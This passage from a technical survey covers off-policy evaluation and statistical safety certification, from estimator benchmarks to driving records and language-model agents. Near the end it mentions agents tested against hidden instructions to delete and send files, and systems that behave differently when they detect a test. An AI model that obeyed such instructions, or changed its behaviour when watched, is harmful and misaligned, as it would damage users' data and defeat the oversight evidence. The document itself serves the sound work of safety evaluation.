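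For the toy system, let the candidates be all θφ with θ between 0 and 10. If ω̂ is 20 per cent too high everywhere, the reweighted reward gives a value of 6 and the gap is −0.2θ, so the interval is 4 to 6. The true value of state 1 is 5. If the analyst ignores the shift in states and sets ω̂ = 1, the interval runs from about −12 to 22. Both intervals contain the true value, but the second is wide because the weights are poor. If the analyst had restricted θ to between 6 and 10, the first set of weights would have given an interval of 4 to 4.8, which misses the true value because the candidates no longer include v.

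With a finite log, the interval needs a second part for sampling error. Zhou and colleagues point out that a more flexible model reduces bias but increases statistical uncertainty, and they designed their method to reduce both at once. They also make unusually weak assumptions about the log. Rewards and next states must follow the system's rules given everything recorded earlier, but the actions may come from any mixture of unknown policies. They had in mind data such as OhioT1DM, a mobile-health dataset with only a few hundred observations, where bootstrap and normal approximations are hard to trust.

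### The whole distribution of returns

All of these intervals are for the average return, but a policy with a good average can still produce very low returns in some runs. Suppose Stay gives +3 or −1 with equal probability instead of always +1. Always staying is still worth 10 on average, but the return now has a standard deviation of about 4.6. Under a normal approximation, one run in twenty earns less than about 2.5, and the average return over the worst twentieth of runs, called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 5 per cent, is about 0.5.

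Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution by applying importance weights to counts instead of returns. Their estimate of the probability that the return is at most x is

F̂(x) = (1/n) × the sum of the weights of all trajectories with return at most x.

They use Thomas and colleagues' 2015 inequality to bound this probability at several values of x. A cumulative probability never falls as x rises, so these bounds extend to a band over the entire curve. Every curve inside the band is a possible return distribution, and the least favourable one gives a lower bound on the mean, a quantile or the CVaR. These lower bounds all hold at once because they come from the same band.

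The method still uses products of ratios, so on the toy system it would need the same runs of Stays. Chandak and colleagues also offer a bootstrap version, whose intervals are often much tighter but don't have guaranteed coverage.

In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the products by adapting fitted Q evaluation. Each target is the recorded reward plus γ times a random draw from the previous round's estimated distribution at the next state. A neural network then learns the quantiles of these targets, with the quantile level as an extra input. They prove that this method estimates the full distribution with the same sample size that standard methods need for the mean alone, and they report that it also estimates the mean more accurately.

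That result measures error across the whole distribution, so it gives a weaker guarantee for the extreme tail. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse one step of distributional evaluation and find that a quantile's error grows in inverse proportion to the probability density there, which is low in the tails. For a normal distribution, their upper limit on the variance of a quantile estimate implies that the one-in-a-thousand quantile needs about 56 times as much data as the median for equal precision. Tail outcomes are also the most likely to be missing from the log when the logging policy rarely does what the target policy would.

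### Benchmark comparisons

Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first large comparison, testing 33 estimators on eight environments, from small graphs to the Atari game Enduro. They varied the horizon, the gap between the two policies, the amount of data and the randomness of the system. They repeated each experiment ten times and computed the true value from 10,000 runs of the target policy.

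No estimator won consistently. The table shows how often the best performers in each group came within 10 per cent of the most accurate estimator for a given condition:

| Estimator | Near the top | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% | badly misspecified value model |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% | random system, large policy mismatch |
| State density ratio (the 2018 method) | 19.0% | long horizon, mild mismatch |
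| MAGIC with multi-step fitted Q evaluation | 17.3% | badly misspecified value model, ample computing time |
| Multi-step fitted Q evaluation | 15.0% | moderate mismatch, ample computing time |
| Per-decision weighted importance sampling | 4.7% | short horizon, mild mismatch |

MAGIC uses a doubly robust correction for part of each trajectory and a value model for the rest. Although it ranked first, it was outside the 10 per cent margin in 70 per cent of cases.

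Two findings went against common assumptions. Doubly robust methods often did worse than the plain value model they were built on, especially with random transitions, long horizons or a behaviour policy that had to be estimated. Policy mismatch was also sometimes a bigger cause of failure than a long horizon. Starting from an easy case, Voloshin and colleagues lengthened the horizon in one experiment and moved the policies apart in another, with the same largest possible trajectory weight in both. Errors became about 10 times larger with the longer horizon and about 100 times larger with the policy mismatch. On Enduro, with 1,000 steps per game, none of the value-based methods convincingly beat averaging the logged returns.

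Fu and colleagues followed in 2021 with DOPE, a benchmark for deep networks. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DOPE as having two collections of datasets, along with policy snapshots from different stages of training. The benchmark scores estimators on absolute error and on how well they rank policies. One ranking measure is the correlation between the estimated and true orders. The other, *regret@k*, is the value lost by choosing the best of the k policies with the highest estimates instead of the best policy overall. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) notes that the importance-sampling baseline had to learn the behaviour policy from the data, which puts it at a disadvantage compared with importance sampling on a log that records action probabilities.

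The leading approach on DOPE has since changed. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) names energy-based transition models, a 2024 method, as the state of the art, well ahead of fitted Q evaluation, doubly robust estimation, importance sampling and DICE. This method learns a model of the system's transitions, an approach that was among the worst in complex environments in the 2019 study. Those poor results were therefore probably due to the models available at the time.

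Fitted Q evaluation was the strongest simple method in 2019, but in the 2021 tests with pre-trained features it was usually too inaccurate to tell the target policy from a worse one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that it often diverged in their preliminary work on policies trained with conservative Q-learning, a popular method for learning from logs. They add that another group had told them the same, but they don't give a frequency. Misranking is less likely when the candidate policies' true values are far apart, but an analyst doesn't know beforehand whether they are.

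Published scores can also overstate an estimator's accuracy. *HOPE* (2023), a study of evaluation in education and healthcare, ran its fitted Q baseline with four convergence thresholds and its DualDICE baseline with three random seeds, then reported the run with the smallest true error for each. This favors the baselines, and someone with only logged data couldn't select runs this way because they wouldn't know the true error.

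### Choosing an estimator without online trials

An analyst usually has several candidate value functions, from different estimators, features or training settings. Squared TD error on held-out data is a misleading way to choose between them, for the same reason that the residual-gradient method is biased, although held-out squared error is the natural criterion in ordinary regression. In the earlier three-state example, the wrong values would have a smaller squared TD error than the right ones, however much held-out data there was.

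Liu and colleagues' *LSTD-Tournament* averages before taking the size of the error, as LSTD does. It gives candidate i a score of

the largest, over all candidates k, of |average of qₖ × TD error of qᵢ|,

and picks the lowest. For the correct function, every one of these averages is zero apart from noise. With state features in the toy system, the averages include ρ, and candidates θ = 4, 5 and 6 score 0.8, 0 and 0.8 at p = 0.8, so the method finds the right one. At p = ½ all three score 0, because A is 0 and the tournament inherits LSTD's blind spot.

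LSTD-Tournament's error bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. The older tournament method BVFT needs 10,000 times as much for the same improvement, because its data requirement grows with the fourth power of the desired accuracy. To test selectors without relying on fitted Q evaluation, Liu and colleagues generated candidate value functions by altering the simulator of Hopper, a hopping robot, and computing values in each altered version. LSTD-Tournament did better than BVFT and the other baselines in this test.

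The guarantee is weak when candidates are similar, as they are when they come from neighbouring settings of one algorithm. It depends on a small TD matrix that uses two candidates as features, and this matrix is nearly singular if the candidates are almost proportional. In the toy system every candidate is a multiple of φ, so the guarantee is vacuous even at p = 0.8, where the method works.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, multiply each TD error by the difference qᵢ − qⱼ instead. If candidate j happens to be correct, this difference is exactly candidate i's error. Taking the worst case over all j means that nobody has to know which candidate that is. A penalty on large differences allows for the possibility that every candidate is somewhat wrong. The plain version still needs a condition on the data similar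 in purpose to an invertible A, though it can hold when candidates are nearly proportional.

A second version weights the records by the density ratio and does not require that condition. With the toy system's discounted occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9 as weights, A is 0.28 for every p, and the three candidates can be distinguished even at p = ½. The analyst must then estimate the ratio, and van der Laan and colleagues provide a third tournament for choosing among ratio estimates.

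In their tests, the plain version was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper and about equal on the DeepOPE benchmark. Weighting helped further in some experiments with controlled overlap. They also found that the normalised variant of LSTD-Tournament, which Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, can choose badly if candidates differ mainly on rare states that the validation data miss. This is a serious drawback when rare failures are the concern.

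If an analyst tries twenty settings and reports the most favourable lower bound, a nominal 95 per cent guarantee no longer holds. Computing each bound at 99.75 per cent confidence restores the guarantee but roughly doubles the data needed, because log(1/δ) rises from 3.0 to 6.0. A selector also returns one of its candidates even if all of them are poor, and gives no warning.

### What the intervals leave out

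Some errors affect the log itself, so they shift the estimate without widening the interval.

**Unrecorded causes of actions.** In the earlier example of hidden good and bad days, the estimated value of state 2 converges to 20 instead of the true value, 10. With a thousand steps and a separate weight for each state and action, the interval is roughly 20 ± 3.2, so the true value is six standard errors below the estimate.

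An analyst can instead ask how strong the hidden influence could be. Suppose it could shift the probability of Stay from its recorded average of 0.2 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. Reweighting the logged Stays within those limits gives any value from 10 to about 23, before accounting for sampling error. This range contains the true value, but only because of a judgment about the operator that can't be made from the logs. Voloshin and colleagues listed this kind of confounding as an open problem for data in which people made the decisions.

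Hidden variables are less of a problem when software chose the logged actions. Chandak and colleagues show that their estimator remains unbiased when states are partly hidden, if the log contains the exact probability of each action given what the software observed. A hidden variable may affect the outcomes, but it can only have influenced the actions through what the software observed.

When action probabilities are missing from the data, they must be estimated. In the earlier example, estimating the chance of Stay as 0.25 instead of 0.2 makes ten-step importance sampling converge to 0.70 instead of 6.51. A confidence interval that treats the estimated ratios as exact will shrink around the wrong value. LSTDQ and fitted Q evaluation avoid this problem.

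A state description can omit relevant history. Suppose Stay pays +1 the first time after a restart and nothing after that, and the log doesn't show how long the machine has been running. Always staying is then worth 1 from state 2 just after a restart. At p = 0.8 the behaviour policy seldom Stays twice, so 80 per cent of logged Stays are first ones, and the average reward across all logged Stays is 0.8. A one-step method projects that average forward forever and estimates 8, with an interval of about ±0.7 from a thousand steps.

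Trajectory importance sampling would be correct on average here because it weights actual sequences. This fits Voloshin and colleagues' results on a small graph with part of the state removed, where hybrid methods did much better than pure value models. However, trajectory importance sampling brings back the long products of ratios.

**Adaptive logging.** Most guarantees assume that the behaviour policy was fixed in advance, but people and learning algorithms change their behaviour in response to results. For example, suppose Stay pays +3 or −1 with equal probability, and an operator tries it once, stops after a −1, and tries it just once more after a +3. The average Stay reward is −1 in half the logs and has a mean of 2 across the other half. The mean over all logs is therefore 0.5 instead of 1, which halves the estimated value of always staying.

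Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, study this problem for systems small enough to tabulate. Their error bounds depend on how often each state and action actually appears in the log, weighted by how often the target policy would reach it and how much its outcome varies. They also prove that enough exploration on average across possible logs isn't sufficient, because an individual log may still explore too little. For every estimator, there is a system and an adaptive way of collecting data that meets the average condition but leaves an error above ½ with probability above ¼.

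### A medical example

The Korean stroke registry that Rhee analysed shows how much such problems can matter. If the p-value for Rhee's first estimate comes from a two-sided normal test, the 95 per cent interval for the learned policy's lead over the doctors is about 0.0048 to 0.0154, which excludes zero.

After Rhee adjusted the outcomes for the patients' condition at admission, the estimate fell to 0.0025, which is outside the first interval. The new interval was about −0.0021 to 0.0071. Retraining the policy may explain some of the drop, but the first interval gave readers no reason to expect a change of that size.

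The effective sample size, equivalent to about 94 patients, was a sign that the first interval might be too narrow. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.0027. With 94 patients, a standard error that small would require the standard deviation of their outcomes to be about 0.026, on a scale where 0.167 is the smallest clinically meaningful difference. Patients' outcomes seem very unlikely to have varied so little, so most of the apparent precision must have come from the value model's assumptions about patients whose doctors hadn't followed the policy.

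## How much data a safety claim about a deployed system needs

The stroke estimates concerned patients' average outcomes. Approval of a system for real use often depends on the rate of rare events, such as catastrophes, and a log large enough to estimate an average may contain none of them. If a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, about 90 per cent of thousand-episode logs will show no failures.

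### What a testable claim contains

The claim that a policy is "safe" is testable only if it specifies what counts as a failure, how long and under what conditions the system operates, the maximum acceptable probability of failure, and how confident the evidence makes us that the true probability is below that maximum. It must also state the assumptions that connect the evidence to the conclusion.

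Suppose that a Stay can break the machine in the toy system. A testable claim would be that a machine that starts in state 2 and Stays ten times, under the same conditions as in the log, breaks with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. The evidence supports this claim at 95 per cent confidence if the same procedure would approve a machine with a higher risk in at most 5 per cent of tests. The length of operation matters because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per episode accumulates to 9.5 per cent over a thousand episodes.

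Whether a policy passes a safety test can depend on how failure is defined. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies for simulated robots and counted an episode as a failure if the robot didn't complete its task or exceeded a budget for unsafe behaviour. One policy for a simulated car failed the task in 1.6 per cent of 10,000 episodes and exceeded the budget in 3.0 per cent. The combined failure rate was 4.6 per cent, but its upper bound was 5.1 per cent, so the policy failed the test, which set a limit of 5 per cent. It would have passed on either measure alone. The size of the budget can matter even more. For an ant-like robot under small adversarial disturbances, the average upper bound was 3 per cent with a budget of 100 and 80 per cent with a budget of 25.

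### Testing the policy directly

The simplest evidence comes from running the policy and counting failures. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper limit

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

because ln 20 is 3.0. A limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean episodes (29,956, to be exact). At 99.9 per cent confidence it takes about 69,000. The number of states, the features and the discount factor don't affect these figures.

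If k failures occur, the exact binomial limit, known as the *Clopper-Pearson* bound, is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5 per cent. It is valid for any n. The usual normal approximation is not, and with no failures it gives an interval of 0 to 0. The middle column below comes from GS and colleagues, and the last column applies the same method to a stricter claim:

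| Failures observed | Episodes for a 5% limit at 90% confidence | Episodes for a 0.01% limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 77 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 105 | 63,000 |
| 10 | 306 | 170,000 |
| 100 | 2,275 | 1.2 million |

The amount of data needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. With 100 failures in 2,275 episodes, the observed rate is 4.4 per cent, and most of those episodes are needed to distinguish that rate from the limit of 5 per cent.

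GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes while certification still looks feasible. That saves effort, but the table assumes testers fix the number of episodes in advance. A policy that fails slightly more than 5 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of passing the 45-episode test. If testers can extend a failed test to 77 episodes and then to 105, the policy's chance of passing at some point rises to about 18 per cent.

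Testing under several conditions also requires more data. To keep 90 per cent confidence across nine noise settings at once, GS and colleagues divide the 10 per cent error allowance by nine, so each setting needs 88 clean episodes instead of 45.

### The price of using another policy's logs

Suppose the episodes come from the behaviour policy μ. Let F be 1 if a trajectory contains a failure and 0 otherwise, and let w be its importance weight. The target policy's failure probability is the average of wF under μ. If no weight exceeds W, this is at most W times the behaviour policy's own failure probability, so n clean logged episodes give an upper limit of

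3W/n.

With W = 100, the requirement rises from 30,000 episodes to 3 million.

Suppose the new policy ran in a random 1 per cent of logged episodes and an old policy ran in the rest. No importance weight can exceed 100, because every trajectory is at least a hundredth as likely in the log as under the new policy. Three million logged episodes would include 30,000 from the new policy, and in the worst case the rest would contain nothing relevant to evaluating it.

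The toy system needs far more data, about 2.9 × 10¹¹ ten-step records, because a run of ten Stays has a weight of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Even a mild shift requires much more data as runs get longer. If each ratio can be as large as 1.43, as when the behaviour policy takes 30 per cent random actions, W passes 100 at the thirteenth step.

One-step methods can need far less data than trajectory weights. If the reward is 1 when the machine breaks and 0 otherwise, the undiscounted ten-step value is the probability of failure. If every Stay carries the same risk, ten Stays carry at most ten times that risk. We therefore only need to show that a single Stay fails at most once in 100,000 attempts, which takes 300,000 Stays without a failure. At p = 0.8, one logged step in nine is a Stay, so the log needs 2.7 million steps. Direct testing would need 30,000 episodes of ten steps, or 300,000 steps.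 The one-step method therefore needs nine times as many steps as direct testing, while trajectory weights need almost ten million times as many.

This saving depends on the assumption that the tenth consecutive Stay is no riskier than the first. A machine that overheats would violate that assumption, but the log would be very unlikely to show it, because the expected number of Stays that come tenth or later in a row is only 0.15 among the 300,000 logged.

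### Why general error bounds require so much more

The LSTDQ bound and others of its type limit the error of a value estimate by a constant times V_max/(1 − γ) × √(C log(1/δ)/n). Suppose the return is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, so that V_max = 1, and take γ = 0.99, C = 1 and a constant of 1. An error of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence then requires

n = 3 × (100/0.0001)² = 3 × 10¹² transitions.

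As on the toy system, the bound allows for much larger TD errors than actually occur. When failures are rare, almost every TD error is close to zero. If a one-state system fails with probability one in a million per step, its discounted failure probability is about 100 times that, or 1 in 10,000. The variance of a single step's outcome is about 10⁻⁶ instead of 1, so a bound based on the variance would need about 3 million transitions. Counting failures gives the same answer, because n steps without a failure limit the risk per step to 3/n and the discounted risk to about 300/n.

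Three million steps also make up 30,000 episodes of 100 steps. The general bound therefore requires a million times as much data as direct testing, even though C = 1 means that distribution shift adds nothing to the requirement in this system. Bounds that use the observed variance, such as the one Thomas and colleagues used for website traffic, reduce this gap somewhat because only their 1/n term depends on the largest possible value.

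GS and colleagues' results show how much the type of bound matters. Their best policy for a simulated point robot earned an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 episodes, but the lower bound on its mean reward was −278. They calculated this bound with Hoeffding's inequality, and their reported figures imply that the range of possible returns was 20,000. The same episodes gave a useful upper bound of 3.3 per cent on the probability of failure.

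### Making failures more common

When a log contains more failures than the target policy would produce, estimating the failure probability from it can take fewer episodes than direct testing. The variance of wF under μ is the average of wF under π, minus p². If every failing trajectory has a weight of 1/100, because μ produces such failures 100 times as often, the variance is about p/100, compared with about p for direct testing. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value would then take about 10,000 logged episodes, compared with about a million episodes of direct testing.

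Engineers testing self-driving cars create this situation deliberately by making dangerous events common in a simulator and then giving each result a lower weight. The weights correct for a change in how other road users behave rather than in the policy. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that researchers have applied this to complete driving systems, but that such methods typically depend on detailed failure data, fully specified prior beliefs or validated simulation models. An error in the model biases the estimate. If other cars cut in twice as often as the model assumes, and only cut-ins cause failures, the estimated risk will be half the true one.

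Accelerated tests without failures also need careful interpretation, because they can need fewer trips than ordinary tests when we know in advance which situations are dangerous. Suppose another car cuts in on 0.5 per cent of real trips and half of simulated ones. A simulated trip then has a weight of 0.01 with a cut-in and 1.99 without one. If only trips with a cut-in could fail, 300 simulations without a failure would support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the real failure rate. If trips without a cut-in could fail too, the same limit would require 60,000 simulations, twice as many as in ordinary testing.

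### What driving records can support

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, estimated that showing self-driving cars to be reliable through road testing alone would take between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the report's human benchmarks as 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing that a vehicle matches these rates takes 275 million miles without a death, or 3.9 million without a reported injury.

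Showing an improvement over human drivers takes much longer. If a fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent below the benchmark, 5 billion miles would produce about 44 deaths instead of 55, a gap just large enough to rule out chance at 95 per cent confidence. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive such distances, and concluded that test-driving alone couldn't establish safety before release.

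The largest published record, from Waymo's driverless taxis in several American cities, now exceeds their lower figures, at about 271 million miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. These figures imply about 3 such crashes, against a human benchmark of 58. The 95 per cent upper limit for a count of 3 is 7.8, or 13 per cent of the benchmark, so chance is very unlikely to explain the reduction if the benchmark is right. For all crashes causing injury, Waymo reports 841 fewer, which implies about 185 against an expected 1,026.

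There is less evidence on deaths alone. The distance driven is about what a fleet with no deaths would need to match the national rate, and the combined figure doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. The national rate may also be the wrong comparison, because the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Quartz adds that the research was peer-reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash reports.

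Claims about a single city need separate evidence. Atlanta accounts for only 8.6 million of the miles. At the average benchmark rate, human drivers would average about 1.8 serious crashes over that distance and would have a 16 per cent chance of having none, so even a record of no serious crashes in Atlanta would be weak evidence by itself.

### Coarse records and earlier evidence

Operational records often lack the details that a safety claim requires. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned action or intervenes, and that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Their example log has 50,000 decisions made under one set of conditions, with two missed dangers and two false alarms. If the log recorded only that four decisions were wrong, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of a missed danger could be from 0.6 to 1.8 in 10,000, depending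 on how many of the four were missed dangers.

Salako and Muhammad find that interpreting such data pessimistically can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions in *conservative Bayesian inference*. In this method, the assessor commits only to a few prior beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses the compatible prior that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose design reviews and past tests justify only the claim, with 90 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts that 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 10,000. About 8,300 clean episodes then give 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure rule. If the prior confidence is only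 50 per cent, about 33,000 are needed. Most of the reduction therefore depends on justifying the initial 90 per cent.

The record also doesn't show whether an intervention prevented a crash or was unnecessary. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, assessors have to estimate what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation. Whether the braking counts as a false alarm can therefore depend on a model.

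### Evaluating language-model agents from logs

AI agents built on language models carry out tasks by issuing a series of text commands, for example to search a website or edit a file. Live tests of a new version can do irreversible damage, so developers would like to evaluate it from the logs of earlier versions instead.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks covering question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping (*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026). The trajectory ratios spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. On the household tasks, the ratio was as large as e³⁵, or about 10¹⁵. With W that large, the zero-failure rule would require more than 10¹⁹ logged episodes without a failure to support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000.

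Their alternative, ADWM, learns a simulator from the logs and runs the new agent in it one step at a time. They compared its ranking of candidate policies with the true ranking, where a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship:

| Method | Mean rank correlation over six comparisons |
|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
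| Doubly robust estimation | −0.15 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |

Liu and colleagues attribute weighted importance sampling's second-best score partly to ties created by numerical underflow, so the score doesn't show that the method works here. ADWM's score is promising but uncertain, because five of the six comparisons had only five candidates and one 95 per cent interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The candidates were also fairly easy to distinguish, since most were the same agent with different shares of its actions, from 0 to 100 per cent, replaced by random ones.

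A ranking can help a developer choose which agent to test next, but it can't support a safety claim, because the best of five agents may still fail too often. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured rankings, not the accuracy of the values, and that they have no bound on the overall error.

### Certificates from logs and from running the policy

Logs can be used to guarantee safety if a filter restricts what the agent may do. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, describe an agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. They use logs to estimate how often each action leads from one situation to another, with a margin of error for each estimate. They then work backwards from the unsafe situations to calculate an upper limit on the risk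 for any agent behind the filter, assuming the worst agent the filter allows and the worst transition probabilities within the margins.

On a grid with known probabilities, the filter's true worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. The certified upper limit on risk was 18.9 per cent with 3,000 logged episodes, 7.2 per cent with 12,000, and 2.3 per cent with 120,000.

Seven agents, mostly language models, were also run behind a filter in a simulated file system. None caused harm in 150 episodes each, which limits each agent's risk to 2 per cent. Pooling all 1,050 episodes limits the average risk across the agents to 0.29 per cent, but not the risk of any particular agent. The limit also depends on the conditions of use. Only 39 of each agent's 150 episodes included an attack, a hidden instruction to delete and send files, so the limit on each agent's risk in episodes with an attack is 7.4 per cent.

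A certificate can also apply to the training data instead of the deployed policy. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) use 200 labelled trajectories to certify that at most a quarter of a selected training set is unsafe. Their method issues no certificate when the data can't support one, and it certified only four of fifteen tasks. In experiments, policies trained on the selected data stayed within the safety budget on twelve tasks, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this.

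| Evidence | Data | Upper limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a robot policy (GS and colleagues) | 10,000 episodes | 3.3% | that policy in that simulator |
| Running an agent behind a filter (Baheri and Wei) | 150 episodes | 2% | that agent, with that mix of tasks and attacks |
| Filter certificate (Baheri and Wei) | 12,000 logged episodes | 7.2% | any agent behind the filter |
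| Training-data certificate (Haroon and Fleming) | 200 labelled trajectories | 25% | the selected training data |

Direct runs give a tighter limit per episode and need less modelling. The filter certificate covers more agents, but it assumes the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past and engineers have listed every possible result of each action. The filter also treats unfamiliar actions cautiously. In the file-system test, the logs contained no examples of the harmful sequences. A method that relied on the observed frequencies certified zero risk, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter blocked the unobserved actions that could lead to harm.

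Their margins of error are too wide for very rare failures. For a single action with two possible outcomes, their formula needs about 184 million observations to certify a risk of 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, even if no failure occurs. The exact binomial limit needs 30,000. For claims at that level, using binomial limits on the critical steps would make sense.

### What voids a claim

A change in the environment can invalidate even a very large test. GS and colleagues' best policy for the point robot failed in 2.9 per cent of episodes with perfect sensors. Random noise equal to 5 per cent of each sensor's range raised the failure rate to 39 per cent. Running more episodes with perfect sensors would have made the first estimate more precise, but would not have shown how often the policy fails with noisy sensors.

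When an update changes the policy, the old version's logs become off-policy data. If the update makes no action more than 1 per cent more likely at any of 100 steps, W is at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and the old logs need about 81,000 clean episodes to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If actions can become up to 10 per cent more likely, the logs need about 410 million. A filter certificate can remain valid when the agent is replaced, but only if the environment, the permissions, the available actions and the definition of harm stay the same.

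Dependent episodes provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes a day for 30 days, and the system always fails in a kind of weather that occurs on one day in 20. The true failure rate is 5 per cent, but there is a 21 per cent chance that the test includes no such day and all 30,000 episodes finish without a failure. The calculation that gives the limit of 1 in 10,000 assumes 30,000 independent trials, but for this risk the test contains only 30.

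When a system behaves differently because it detects a test, overlap fails. Whether a test is under way is then part of the state, and the test data contain no examples of the state in which no test is under way. Neither more tests of the same kind nor importance weights can help. Records from real use can help if the system can't distinguish monitored episodes from the rest. The filter certificate also covers such a system, because it assumes the worst behaviour the filter permits, but the environment must still respond as it did in the logs.

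### Staged release

Releasing a system gradually provides on-policy data from real conditions while limiting the number of people exposed. After n episodes without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability is 3/n. If the true probability is within that limit, the expected number of failures in a next stage of n/3 episodes is at most one. Starting from 300 test episodes without a failure, about 16 such stages bring the total to 30,000.

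Checking the limit after every stage doesn't weaken the 95 per cent guarantee if the release stops at the first failure. The calculated limit is wrong only when it falls below the true risk, and the system has at most a 5 per cent chance of running without failure up to the first stage where that happens. Continuing after a failure requires a different calculation, as the extended 45-episode test showed.

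Salako and Muhammad describe Bishop and colleagues' "confidence bootstrapping", a Bayesian version that uses each period of safe operation to support a claim about a limited period ahead. Evidence also accumulates much faster after release. An earlier Waymo analysis covered 56.7 million miles, but the total had passed 220 million by March 2026, and the fleet added about 50 million more in the next three months. Kalra and Paddock's objection still applies to the early stages, when the public was already sharing the road with cars whose fatality risk nobody could measure precisely.

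If even one failure would be unacceptable, the first stages of deployment need some other protection, such as a filter or a human who can intervene. The data from those stages then measure the policy and its protection together. Removing the protection creates a new system, so the count of episodes without a failure restarts from zero unless assessors can establish what would have happened without each intervention.

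Logs are still useful for deciding which policy to release first. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking agents offline, then running a few live tests on the best candidates or on those that are hardest to distinguish. If the choice is final before release, ranking errors may waste live tests, but they don't invalidate a limit based on the episodes that follow.
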